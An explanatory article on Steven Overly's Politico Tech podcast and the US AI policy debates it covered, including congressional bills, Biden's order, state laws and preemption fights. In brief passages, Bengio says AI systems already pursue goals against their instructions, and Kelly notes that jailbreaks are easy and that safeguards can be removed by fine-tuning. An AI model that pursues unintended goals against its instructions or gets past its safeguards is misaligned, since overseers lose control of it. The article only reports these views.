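# Steven Overly and the Politico Tech podcast on AI policy in Washington

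## Who is Steven Overly, and what is Politico Tech?

Steven Overly is a journalist in Washington, D.C. From mid-2023 to the end of 2025, he hosted Politico Tech, a podcast about technology, politics and policy from Politico, a news organisation that covers government in Washington, Brussels and other capitals. During that time, the Biden administration tried to set rules for artificial intelligence, the second Trump administration dropped many of them, and politicians in both parties fought over whether states could write their own. Overly interviewed many of the people involved, including members of Congress, White House advisers, company founders and some of the industry's sharper critics. His role was to ask questions, so the opinions in an episode are usually the guest's.

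### Career before the podcast

Overly started at The Washington Post and stayed seven years. He covered technology, biotechnology and venture capital in the Washington region for the paper's Capital Business section, including the quick rise and decline of LivingSocial, a local company that sold discount deals online, as Roush (2023) recounted in *Overly to host “Politico Tech” podcast*. The Post then moved him to federal technology policy. After that he led its coverage of emerging technologies, including AI and driverless vehicles, according to his own biography. In 2015 he won a Knight-Bagehot Fellowship, which funds a year of study in finance, accounting and economics for journalists at Columbia University, and he earned a master's degree in journalism there.

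Overly joined Politico in May 2017. The 2016 election had left Washington suspicious of the big internet companies, and he first covered the investigations that followed into data privacy, disinformation, online speech and market power. He also covered Silicon Valley's lobbying in response. In early 2021 he became a trade reporter. Meridian's speaker biography, *Steven Overly*, lists the Biden administration's trade fights with China and the European Union as his main subject in those years.

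Talking Biz News, a site that tracks job moves in business journalism, later reported that he was leaving the trade beat for "a new project" at Politico. The project was the Politico Tech podcast, and on 1 August 2023 Roush, the site's founder, wrote that Overly was now hosting it.

Overly began covering AI as a host in 2023. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he was still covering trade, though he had written about AI years earlier at the Post.

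### A new show in an old feed

Overly partly took over an existing podcast and partly started a new one. A podcast reaches listeners through a feed, a list of episodes that their apps check and download, and a publisher can change a show's name and host while keeping the feed and its subscribers. Politico Tech's feed goes back to 3 March 2020, the date of the first episode in Pod Engine's directory listing, *POLITICO Tech*. At the time, Politico used the feed for a daily podcast called Politico Dispatch, and the web address of the show's listing on the radio service TuneIn still contains that name.

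The programme was new. Annie Allen, the executive producer of Politico's events division, wrote in an April 2025 staff memo that Overly had helped "create and launch" it. The memo, which Roush (2025) published in *Politico taps Overly as editorial director of Politico Live*, credits him as host and producer of "all 381 episodes" up to then. By the end of 2025 the feed held 1,037 episodes. Politico added only about thirty between the memo and December, so some 600 must predate Overly, and a search of the feed will return many interviews he had no part in.

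Overly hosted almost all of the 381 episodes, but Politico colleagues stood in for him on at least two. Nirmal Mulaikal, who also co-hosted Politico's energy podcast, guest-hosted an episode about power supplies for data centres on 31 January 2025, according to Politico's description of the episode. On 3 July 2025, Phelim Kine, who reports on China for Politico, guest-hosted a conversation with the writer Patrick McGee about Apple's dependence on Chinese factories.

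Politico Tech began as a daily podcast. In the spring of 2024, Politico advertised it as "your daily download" on technology's disruption of politics and policy, and Project Liberty's *Steven Overly*, a speaker biography for an event that November, still called it a daily podcast. Episodes came out on most weekdays until 7 March 2025. Politico then cut the schedule to Mondays and Thursdays, which lasted about six weeks, and from 1 May it released one episode a week, on Thursdays.

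The second cut came just after Overly changed jobs. Allen's memo of 14 April 2025 announced his appointment as editorial director of Politico Live, North America, the division that runs Politico's public events. He would shape the editorial content of each event and keep hosting the podcast "for the time being", which he did for another eight months.

Most weekly episodes ran 18 to 28 minutes. The longest, at 41 minutes, was an October 2025 interview with Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. Of the 31 episodes released between 1 May and 18 December 2025, including one repeat, 24 mention AI in their descriptions. The others covered topics such as cryptocurrency, the space industry and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms.

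### The three usual kinds of episode

Most often Overly talked to one guest from outside Politico. On 14 August 2025 the guest was Dean Ball, who left the government that week. As an adviser in the White House's science office, Ball had helped write the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. According to Politico's description, they discussed the government's role in regulating AI, the prospect of a market bubble, and Trump's decision to let China buy American microchips. That decision concerns export controls, which are government limits on selling specified goods or technology to other countries.

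In six of the 31 weekly episodes, Overly interviewed Politico's own reporters. On 11 December 2025, for example, Gabby Miller and Brendan Bordelon joined him to discuss Trump's announcement that he would sign an executive order aimed at banning state AI laws. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government based on powers the president already has, whereas a law must pass both houses of Congress and normally needs the president's signature. Listeners also needed to understand preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Politico expected the order to set off a legal battle with state governments.

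An episode with a reporter is a different kind of evidence from one with a guest such as Ball, who had worked on the policy he was discussing and had a view of it to defend. Miller and Bordelon were explaining a dispute they covered as reporters.

The third kind was recorded at a conference or other event, often with an audience. For the episode of 20 November 2025, Overly interviewed Dario Gil, the Energy Department's undersecretary for science, on stage at the Aspen Cyber Summit in Washington. They discussed the administration's energy priorities, competition with China and the future of federal research. Overly was taping episodes at events well before he had a job in events. In September 2024 he taped an episode with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the House's task force on AI, at Politico's AI & Tech Summit, according to Politico's listing. Allen's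 memo mentions other tapings at the British embassy, the CES technology fair in Las Vegas and the 2024 Democratic convention in Chicago.

After April 2025, his two jobs sometimes overlapped. On 18 September, he and two Politico reporters spent an episode picking out the most notable moments of that year's AI & Tech Summit. By then he was responsible for the content of such events.

### Who made it, and what survives

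Besides presenting, Overly worked with a senior producer and, by his own account, was responsible for nearly every stage of an episode, including the story's angle, guest booking, the script and social media promotion. The producers' work is less clear because the credits give only their names and titles. Alex Keeney is credited as a senior audio producer in May 2025. Mulaikal is credited as producer of Politico Tech from that month through the end of the year, and Kara Tabor, another audio producer, shares the credits for one episode in August.

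He also kept writing daily news and longer pieces for Politico. An interview could become an article, as his conversation with Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, did.

For many episodes, the only text Politico published is a short description. It gives the guest, date and subject, but it's a poor guide to what the guest argued, because Politico wrote these descriptions to attract listeners and often put the question in its own words. The recordings and transcripts are better, though Pod Engine has transcribed only 370 of the 1,053 episodes it counts, and its transcripts contain mistakes. An excerpt from October 2026 misspells the surname of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as both "Amadei" and "Amode".

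### What happened after December 2025

The episode of 18 December 2025 was an interview with Scott Kupor, the director of the federal government's personnel office. It was about the Tech Force, a plan to recruit a thousand people with skills in AI and other technical fields into federal agencies. Politico's description of the episode includes no farewell or notice of a break, but no new episodes followed, and a copy of Politico's feed from June 2026 still has the Kupor interview at the top.

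Politico was still interested in podcasts in February 2026, when its vice president for audio and video, Ben Reininga, called them a "big part" of its strategy, as Brooker (2026) reported in *Why audio and video is 'big part' of Politico growth strategy*. That month the company launched a daily podcast in Brussels under the name of its Playbook newsletters. It had cut about 3 per cent of its staff in January, but there's little evidence that the cuts explain the lack of new Politico Tech episodes. Brooker lists the teams that Politico offered voluntary buyouts, and audio isn't one of them. Overly's move to the events division seems a more plausible reason, since Allen had presented him as a temporary host from the start, but this is a guess.

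On 16 September 2026 Politico launched Decoded, a technology policy initiative that draws on nearly 50 journalists in Washington, Sacramento, London, Brussels and elsewhere. It has a daily newsletter and a series of conferences called Decoded Summits, the first of which opened in Washington the same day. *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative* (Roush, 2026) names the editors in charge and the newsletter's four writers. The writers include Bordelon and Calder McHugh, who was Overly's guest in February 2025 to talk about Joe Rogan's audience. The article mentions neither Overly nor a podcast.

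The podcast came back as part of Decoded, in the same feed. It was running again by 15 October 2026 and is now described as a programme that "explores the people, policy battles and market forces" shaping technology around the world. On 19 October, Pod Engine listed 16 more episodes than another directory had listed for the feed in December 2025. If the two directories count in the same way, the new programme was only a few weeks old.

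McHugh is one of its presenters. When he discussed the midterm elections on New York public radio in November 2026, WNYC's *How Big Tech Lost the Midterms* introduced him as "co-host of POLITICO's Decoded podcast". It isn't clear who the other host or hosts are.

Pod Engine lists Overly as the host, but this is probably left over from 2025. The listing still uses the name Politico Tech, nobody from the show has claimed it, and it gives the schedule as weekly even though the three episodes shown below came out within five days. The best available evidence of Overly's current job is his social media profile, which has named him editorial director of Politico Live, a post he took up in April 2025.

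So interviews from the new programme shouldn't be attributed to Overly without further evidence that he conducted them. One example is the episode of 15 October 2026 with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The same day, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith pushes back on Vice President JD Vance’s visa fraud* (Bishop, 2026) reported from a Politico interview in which Smith disputed Vance's grounds for blocking Microsoft from sponsoring foreign workers for permanent residency. Smith said someone had "failed to inform the vice president accurately about our numbers". The conversation resembles those Overly used to have on Politico Tech and appeared in the same feed, but there is no good reason to credit him with it.

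## What did lawmakers and Biden officials tell Overly about regulating AI?

When Overly took over the podcast, some senators still hoped to pass one large AI law. The Senate Judiciary Committee had held a hearing on AI rules in May 2023. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), a review by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, describes the debate at that time as "far more fear-based" than it later became. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, was working on a plan with three other senators. But the two senators who discussed AI legislation on Overly's show in 2023, one from each party, told him to expect something much smaller.

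### The case for a smaller bill

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican and one of the four senators working on the plan, told Overly that he didn't expect sweeping legislation on AI (Politico, *One GOP senator's case against a big AI bill*, 3 August 2023). He had no general objection to big technology bills, and had drafted the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, with Schumer (ChinaTalk, *Sen. Young on Tech Legislation (AI, Chips, Chevron, Civil Service)*).

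Young thought much of the necessary law already existed. Laws against lending discrimination, for example, apply whether an employee or a computer model rejects the applicant. He told Overly that such laws "merely need to be applied to current and to future circumstances", a remark the law firm Akin quoted in *All Eyes on Senate AI Forums* (2023). He predicted that the Senate would focus on giving federal agencies the staff and money to enforce them.

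According to Politico's description of the episode, this approach also extends to bias, national security and even "doomsday scenarios". It's easier to see how it would work for bias, because civil rights agencies have handled discrimination cases for decades, but Congress never wrote a law with an AI system that escapes its developers' control in mind. Young nevertheless repeated his forecast in January 2024, telling an audience at a Washington think tank that the Senate would produce several narrower bills, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

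Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat, also wanted Congress to aim lower, but his reason was that he doubted it could pass many of the new AI rules he thought the country needed. His interview is undated, but the R Street Institute called it recent in its *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) that autumn. Politico's article about the conversation, *Warner on AI regulation*, gives his argument at some length.

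Warner began with social media. Congress had let the companies build their products first, and then spent years on hearings and proposals about privacy, disinformation and market power. "Our record in social media is a big fat zippo," he said. He concluded that lawmakers shouldn't wait again for the industry to solve its own problems, and that they shouldn't try to deal with every risk of AI in a single law, because they might then pass nothing.

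Warner proposed starting where AI could do the most damage soonest, and picked elections and financial markets. A convincing deepfake (a fake video, image or recording made with AI) could do harm in either before anyone had time to correct it. He was considering requiring labels on deepfakes, though he had reservations about leaving the labelling to companies. He was also considering rules on bias and heavier penalties under existing laws for using AI to undermine an election or a market.

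To impose penalties, lawmakers have to decide whether the person who made the deepfake or the company whose software produced it should pay. Congress largely settled this question for social media in the 1990s with Section 230, which shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. Warner said that even its strongest supporters in Congress had told him they didn't expect it to cover AI. Section 230 is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a message board because the company's own system writes the text.

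Some of Warner's colleagues wanted a new federal agency for AI. He didn't oppose one, but Republicans controlled the House and he wouldn't put all his "eggs in that basket". His own bipartisan bill on foreign-owned technology had recently stalled, even with White House support. He expected trouble for a narrow AI bill too, especially one that touched on elections.

A small law can become an excuse for not passing a larger one. Warner accepted that some people would treat his bill as all that Congress was going to do. "I will take that risk because we've been so pathetic on social media," he said.

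Another possible handicap for Congress was that few of its members knew much about computers. Overly raised this with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and one of the few with a background in computer science. Lieu told him that lawmakers don't need technical expertise to regulate AI, according to Politico's *Rep. Ted Lieu on what he wants to see from Congress*. His view has some merit, since Congress also regulates medicines and aircraft, and relies on specialist agencies for the details.

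But with AI, much of the specialist knowledge was inside the companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, told Axios (2024) that he was "made uneasy" by how much more the industry knew about the technology than lawmakers did. House leaders apparently saw some value in expertise. When they set up an AI task force in February 2024, they chose Lieu and Jay Obernolte to lead it (Thierer, 2024), and Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

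### The Senate AI roadmap and what followed

Schumer's group of four senators, the Senate AI Working Group, published the Senate AI roadmap in May 2024. The group had held nine forums the previous autumn on subjects including the workforce, elections, copyright, national security and safeguards against AI risks. The roadmap called for a large increase in research funding and for legislation in areas such as job training. It only made recommendations, so other senators would still have to write and pass the bills.

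Overly did three interviews about the roadmap in quick succession. On the morning of its release, he spoke to Reggie Babin, a lawyer and lobbyist at Akin who had been Schumer's chief counsel until 2022. Young returned two days later, for *Sen. Todd Young delves into the new AI roadmap* (2024), to discuss how lawmakers might turn the plan into law and the emerging political divisions. By then the Senate was moving in the direction Young had described to Overly nine months earlier.

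The next guest, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, was a computer scientist and former White House adviser, and one of the experts the senators had consulted. According to Politico's description, he told Overly that the roadmap favoured the technology industry and failed to deal with risks such as bias and deception. Others who followed the process were also angry, and one complained in Tech Policy Press that the senators had offered money for defence projects and narrow technical research but only "superficial lip service" on civil rights, and had ignored what the Biden administration had already done.

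Part of this disagreement is about whether existing law is enough. If Young was right that agencies could use it to handle bias, the roadmap didn't need to cover the problem in much detail. Otherwise, the senators had spent months consulting people and then left out one of the main problems those people had raised.

Congress didn't follow the roadmap with a major AI law. The clearest new federal rule on AI came a year later, in May 2025, when Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, but the House had not acted on it when Reason surveyed the AI bills then before Congress.

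Warner correctly predicted how much Congress could pass, but not what the legislation would cover. By the end of 2025, Congress had not passed a law against deepfakes in elections or financial markets, created an AI agency, or settled who should be liable. The DEFIANCE Act applies to people who make deepfake images. The AI LEAD Act, which would make AI companies liable, was still pending when Reason wrote about it. The R Street Institute found that by mid-2025, members of Congress were more concerned with China and state AI laws.

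### Three guests who wanted more

In the months around the roadmap's release, Overly also talked to people who wanted stronger action on AI but disagreed about what was wrong with it.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, discussed his change of career on the podcast on 8 February 2024. According to Politico, he had spent decades making AI smarter but now wanted to stop it from destroying humanity, and was pressing governments for new policies.

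Bengio explained the technical side of this fear in a later interview with the World Economic Forum. A modern AI system learns its behaviour from experience instead of having developers write it out line by line. Bengio compared this to raising a baby tiger without knowing whether the adult will be friendly. He said that AI systems already had "goals that we did not put in", and that some of these went against their instructions. On this account, more capable systems are more dangerous because they can do more to pursue goals that nobody chose.

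Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, came on the show on 9 April 2024 to argue for a big AI law, which he and other experts were urging Schumer to pass. But he didn't think AI was very intelligent, and Politico titled the episode *One critic's case for why artificial intelligence is actually dumb*.

A month earlier, Marcus had explained to Derek Robertson, another Politico journalist, how he held both views. "I still think AI is stupid; that's why it's dangerous," he said in *5 questions for Gary Marcus* (Robertson, 2024). He complained that language models couldn't distinguish truth from falsehood. Their output included made-up facts, a fault known as hallucination, so anyone who wanted to produce convincing falsehoods could use them.

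If a company built a much more intelligent model that rarely made mistakes, Marcus would have less reason to worry, but Bengio would have more unless the company could also show what goals the model had.

Marcus told Robertson that he wouldn't be surprised if the technology fizzled out to some extent, but models have become far more capable since. His proposals could apply just as well to these models. He wanted the government to state clearly that Section 230 wouldn't protect AI companies, and to make them liable for the harm they cause. He also wanted a cabinet-level AI agency and a law requiring independent experts to weigh the risks and benefits before a company released a product like ChatGPT to 100 million people. This was close to the sort of programme Warner thought Congress would never pass.

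Clark's interview came out around the start of May 2024. His company, Anthropic, develops the Claude models, and he argued that building a safe model would set the company apart from competitors. He was in Washington to push for safety tests and product standards. Overly asked whether such rules would end up helping established companies like Anthropic, according to Politico.

The question was fair, because testing costs money and a company with billions of dollars can pay for it more easily than a new competitor can. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. But without common tests, a government has to take companies' word that their models are safe. Clark had told Axios that January that industry and government should make AI "boring", with standard testing like that in other industries. He also warned against designing "perfect, intricate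 regulatory regimes" when the country was starting from almost nothing, which put him closer to Warner than to Marcus on how fast to regulate.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made a harsher version of the charge in October 2025, when he accused Clark of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Reed Albergotti of Semafor reported the attack in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) and thought it was a convenient argument for people who wanted AI to advance faster. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the rules it asks for, but support for the tests should depend more on whether they would find anything dangerous.

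### Biden's AI order

The White House acted on its own while Congress was still discussing AI. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, as saying that the president had told his staff they couldn't "move at a normal government pace". Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The next day, Overly released a 12-minute interview with Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, who helped design the order.

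The order set out eight principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and gave federal agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. It also required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government when they were training one and to share their safety test results. Buchanan discussed this requirement at greater length on another podcast, Geopolitics Decanted, in *All Things AI*.

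His conversation with Overly centered on the message that the United States would both create AI and regulate it. In *The TL;DR on Biden's AI EO* (2023), Politico said the message was meant for Washington, Silicon Valley and the world. The timing suited a world audience because Britain was about to host world leaders at a summit on AI safety. In another episode, *In the battle for AI leadership*, Overly and his Politico colleague Eugene Daniels discussed how Britain and the United States were competing to lead on the subject.

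By May 2024 the administration also wanted to talk about AI's benefits. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, came on the podcast to describe a "next chapter" focused on what AI could do for people.

### Testing with the British

The competition with Britain soon became a partnership. In *Inside Michelle Donelan's British tech invasion* (2023), Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, told Overly that the two countries would work together against the risks of AI. She and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed an agreement to do so on 1 April 2024, and Overly's next interview with Donelan came out the following day.

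Under the agreement, the two countries' AI safety institutes would help each other develop tests for the most advanced models. They would also share information and exchange staff, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Donelan told Parliament in *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) that she wanted the two countries' work to be "interoperable", so that researchers in one country could use the other's work.

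Overly asked in the episode what this would mean in practice. The agreement gave neither government the power to make a company hand over a model, but companies did cooperate. That November, the two institutes published a joint test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had examined before its release. In December, they published a joint test of OpenAI's o1.

### Elizabeth Kelly and the AI Safety Institute

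The American partner in those tests was the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to help carry out Biden's order. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, talked to Overly on 26 July 2024, the order's 270-day deadline for a batch of safety guidelines. The episode, *It's a big deadline day for Biden's AI executive order*, covered the guidelines and the future of Kelly's office. Overly also published a written interview with her, *5 questions for the AI Safety Institute's Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), in a Politico newsletter.

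Kelly rejected the idea that safety slows innovation. She argued that people won't use a technology they don't trust, so safer AI would gain more users and the extra demand would fund further advances. This may be true of hospitals or banks, which have a lot to lose from a bad system, but it fits ordinary consumers less well, since the 100 million people in Marcus's complaint started using ChatGPT without waiting for an independent review.

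She was franker about the state of the technology. When Overly asked what was overhyped, she named many of the methods companies were using to make AI safe. She said jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, were "too easy". People could also remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it further. Watermarks, the hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, were easy to strip. The institute's draft guidelines, released that morning, advised developers on how to keep people from misusing their models, but they were voluntary.

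Kelly also told Overly that "there's only so much the administration can do alone". She wanted Congress to pass a privacy law and spend more on research, safety and skilled staff. Five days later, she said the institute hoped to start testing companies' models before release "in the months ahead", as Brody (2024) reported in *US AI Safety Institute positioned to start testing top firms' advanced models*. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to such testing in August. Young co-sponsored a bill to establish the institute permanently in law, but Congress didn't pass it.

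That made the administration's work easy to undo, and Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Less than three weeks later, Bengio returned to the podcast for *An AI safety expert's plea in Paris* (2025). World leaders were about to meet in Paris for another AI summit, and governments that had once met to discuss the risks now wanted to adopt AI quickly. Bengio urged them not to give up on safety.

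Kelly announced her departure in the same period, MLex reported. The institute continued after she left and the order ended. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it as the government's main contact with AI companies for testing. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has since proposed a bill to expand its role. The center would determine the industry's best practice on a particular risk, and companies whose models met that standard would gain protection from liability under state law.

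## How did Overly cover state AI laws and Trump's AI policy?

State legislatures were ahead of Congress on AI regulation by the spring of 2024. Colorado and Connecticut were considering laws on AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and California was working on a bill about the most powerful models. Politico Tech covered all three that year. After Trump returned to office, the debate shifted to whether Washington could stop the states from regulating AI at all.

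### Colorado and Connecticut

Mallory Culhane, who wrote Politico's Morning Tech newsletter, sat in for Overly on 27 March 2024 for Politico's *Connecticut is looking to be a first mover on AI regulation*. Culhane interviewed James Maroney, the state senator who wrote Connecticut's bill and had helped pass the state's data privacy law in 2022.

In September 2023, Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico that technology lobbyists were "fanning out to state capitals" to head off strict rules and were in frequent contact with Maroney, the Connecticut senator preparing a push on AI. His bill failed in May 2024 after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it, as Lazzaro (2024) recounted in *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out*.

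Colorado's legislature passed a similar bill that month. Culhane returned to the podcast, this time as Overly's guest, to discuss the lobbying in both states and the pressure on Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, to veto the bill. Polis signed it with reservations. On 23 May Overly interviewed Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who had pushed it through, for Politico's *How did Colorado pass an AI law?* (2024).

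The Colorado law covered "high-risk" systems, those that play a large part in important decisions about people. Developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harms such as algorithmic discrimination, and to assess their tools' effects, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law* (2025). If a hiring program kept rejecting older applicants, for example, its developer couldn't leave the problem entirely to the employer. Companies would also have to notify people when such a system helped make a decision about them.

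Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, objected to "a costly patchwork of state laws" in *State AI laws spark specter of burdensome patchwork* and asked Congress to write national rules. A small company that sells hiring software across the country would struggle to check it against dozens of different laws. But Congress had no national rules ready, and states that waited for them would have had no new rules in the meantime.

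Rodriguez and Overly also discussed the coming fight over Colorado's AI law. In August 2025 the legislature delayed the law until the end of June 2026. In StateScoop's *The cost of delaying Colorado's AI Act*, state representative Brianna Titone complained of pressure from Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. The department argued that companies could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race, sex and religion into account, which it said was unconstitutional.

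Polis signed a replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled, and the original law never took effect. From January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system helps decide something important about them. They must also explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

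### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass deaths or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules, and employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection.

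Yoshua Bengio, who had been on Overly's show that February, supported the bill. Its supporters pointed out that the big developers had already promised governments to test their models for serious dangers, so the bill would mostly require them to keep that promise. The cost threshold also exempted small companies.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Critics said a developer can't foresee everything that other people will do with a model, especially one that anyone can download and alter. They also said fear of lawsuits would discourage companies from releasing such models. OpenAI argued that rules on catastrophic risk should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, and after the legislature made some of them, it concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

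The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to decide whether to sign it. In *Newsom's AI dilemma* (2024), a 13-minute episode from 6 September, Overly asked Politico reporter Jeremy White who had the most influence over Newsom and how the decision might affect regulation in Washington.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message he complained that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He wrote that a small model in a risky setting would escape the rules, and that the public might feel safer than it was. He was right that size is a crude measure of danger. But a model's ability to help someone build a weapon depends more on its general capability than on where a customer installs it, and in 2024 the most capable models were generally the expensive ones. California could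 also have passed a second law for risky uses of small models.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

On 9 October 2025, Overly interviewed Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose and a former technology entrepreneur, on the podcast. Mahan was pressing city employees to use AI for jobs such as planning bus routes and processing business permits. According to Politico, he and Overly discussed the new state law SB 53, the risk of overregulating technology and Mahan's recent criticism of Newsom.

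### The state-law moratorium

By then Congress had tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 House Republicans put the state-law moratorium, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations, into Trump's "big, beautiful" budget bill. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could pass it without Democratic votes.

The House narrowly passed the bill on 22 May. That day Overly released an interview about the moratorium with Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. According to Politico's description of the episode, the moratorium had support from industry but drew fierce opposition from state attorneys general and people worried about AI safety, and even some opponents of technology regulation found it too broad and too long.

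Their complaint is understandable because Congress usually sets a federal rule when it preempts state laws, but the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them. It would also have lasted until 2035, even though ChatGPT was less than three years old when it was proposed.

Three weeks after the Hammond interview, Overly discussed the moratorium with Tate Reeves, the Republican governor of Mississippi, who was trying to attract data centres. Governors like Reeves had reason to want the industry's investment, but the moratorium would have taken power away from them. Several Republican governors opposed it, and many objections concerned child safety and states' rights. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The next day Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) discussed the defeat in a Lawfare podcast episode titled *The AI Moratorium Goes Down in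 Flames*.

### Trump's order and preemption since

Trump signed his order against state AI laws on December 11 that year, and Overly's episode about it with Miller and Bordelon came out the same day. Politico later updated the episode "to correct a mischaracterization of Andreessen Horowitz's policy position", but did not specify the mistake in its notice. The error was awkward because the firm was prominent in the campaign against state AI laws and Overly had interviewed one of its partners, Katherine Boyle, in March.

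A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump used less direct methods. He told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it considered burdensome, and states with "onerous" ones could lose some federal broadband money. He also told his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state rules.

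The administration has since kept trying to override state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

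Jay Obernolte, the California Republican whom Overly had interviewed in 2024, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill in June 2026 that might settle the matter. It would override certain state laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

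Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53's main requirements fall into two of those areas. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and apply general laws, such as those against fraud.

In November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. This would protect laws like SB 53, but companies would still face the differing state rules they had asked Congress to prevent.

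At the end of November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible.

### The AI Action Plan

The fight with the states was part of a wider effort to help AI companies grow. Trump published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and the next day Overly discussed it with Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the libertarian Abundance Institute. Politico described the plan as mostly "a gift to Silicon Valley".

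*Unpacking America's AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, summarises the plan's themes as deregulation, infrastructure, support for workers and American leadership abroad. The plan directed agencies to look for federal rules that slowed AI down and to make it easier to build data centres. It also advised them to consider a state's AI regulations when handing out certain funds, which put less pressure on states than the December order did.

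Politico thought the plan favored technology companies but also drew them into Trump's "war on wokeness". The government would buy language models only from developers whose products it considered free of ideological bias. This new rule was vague, since people disagree about what an unbiased answer looks like.

The plan still addressed safety. It called for research into how AI systems reach their answers and how to control them, and it had the Commerce Department's testing centre examine advanced models for national security risks. It didn't require developers to submit their models for these tests.

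Three weeks later, Overly interviewed Dean Ball, the plan's co-author, for 21 minutes. Ball talked for more than three hours on another podcast that month, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. He had been sceptical of state AI regulation before he joined the government, and had taken part in a Lawfare discussion of the SB 1047 veto, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). He later told the journalist Derek Thompson, in The Ringer's *American democracy as we know it might not survive this technology* (2026), that he left the White House because the plan was finished, officials were eager to carry it out, and he could do more as "an independent writer and thinker".

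Some Republicans had doubts about other parts of Trump's programme. Senator Todd Young, who had told Overly in 2023 that existing law covered much of AI, returned to the podcast in June 2025 and criticised Trump's cuts to research funding. He wanted the government to spend more on AI research, and the cuts affected the agencies and universities that would do it.

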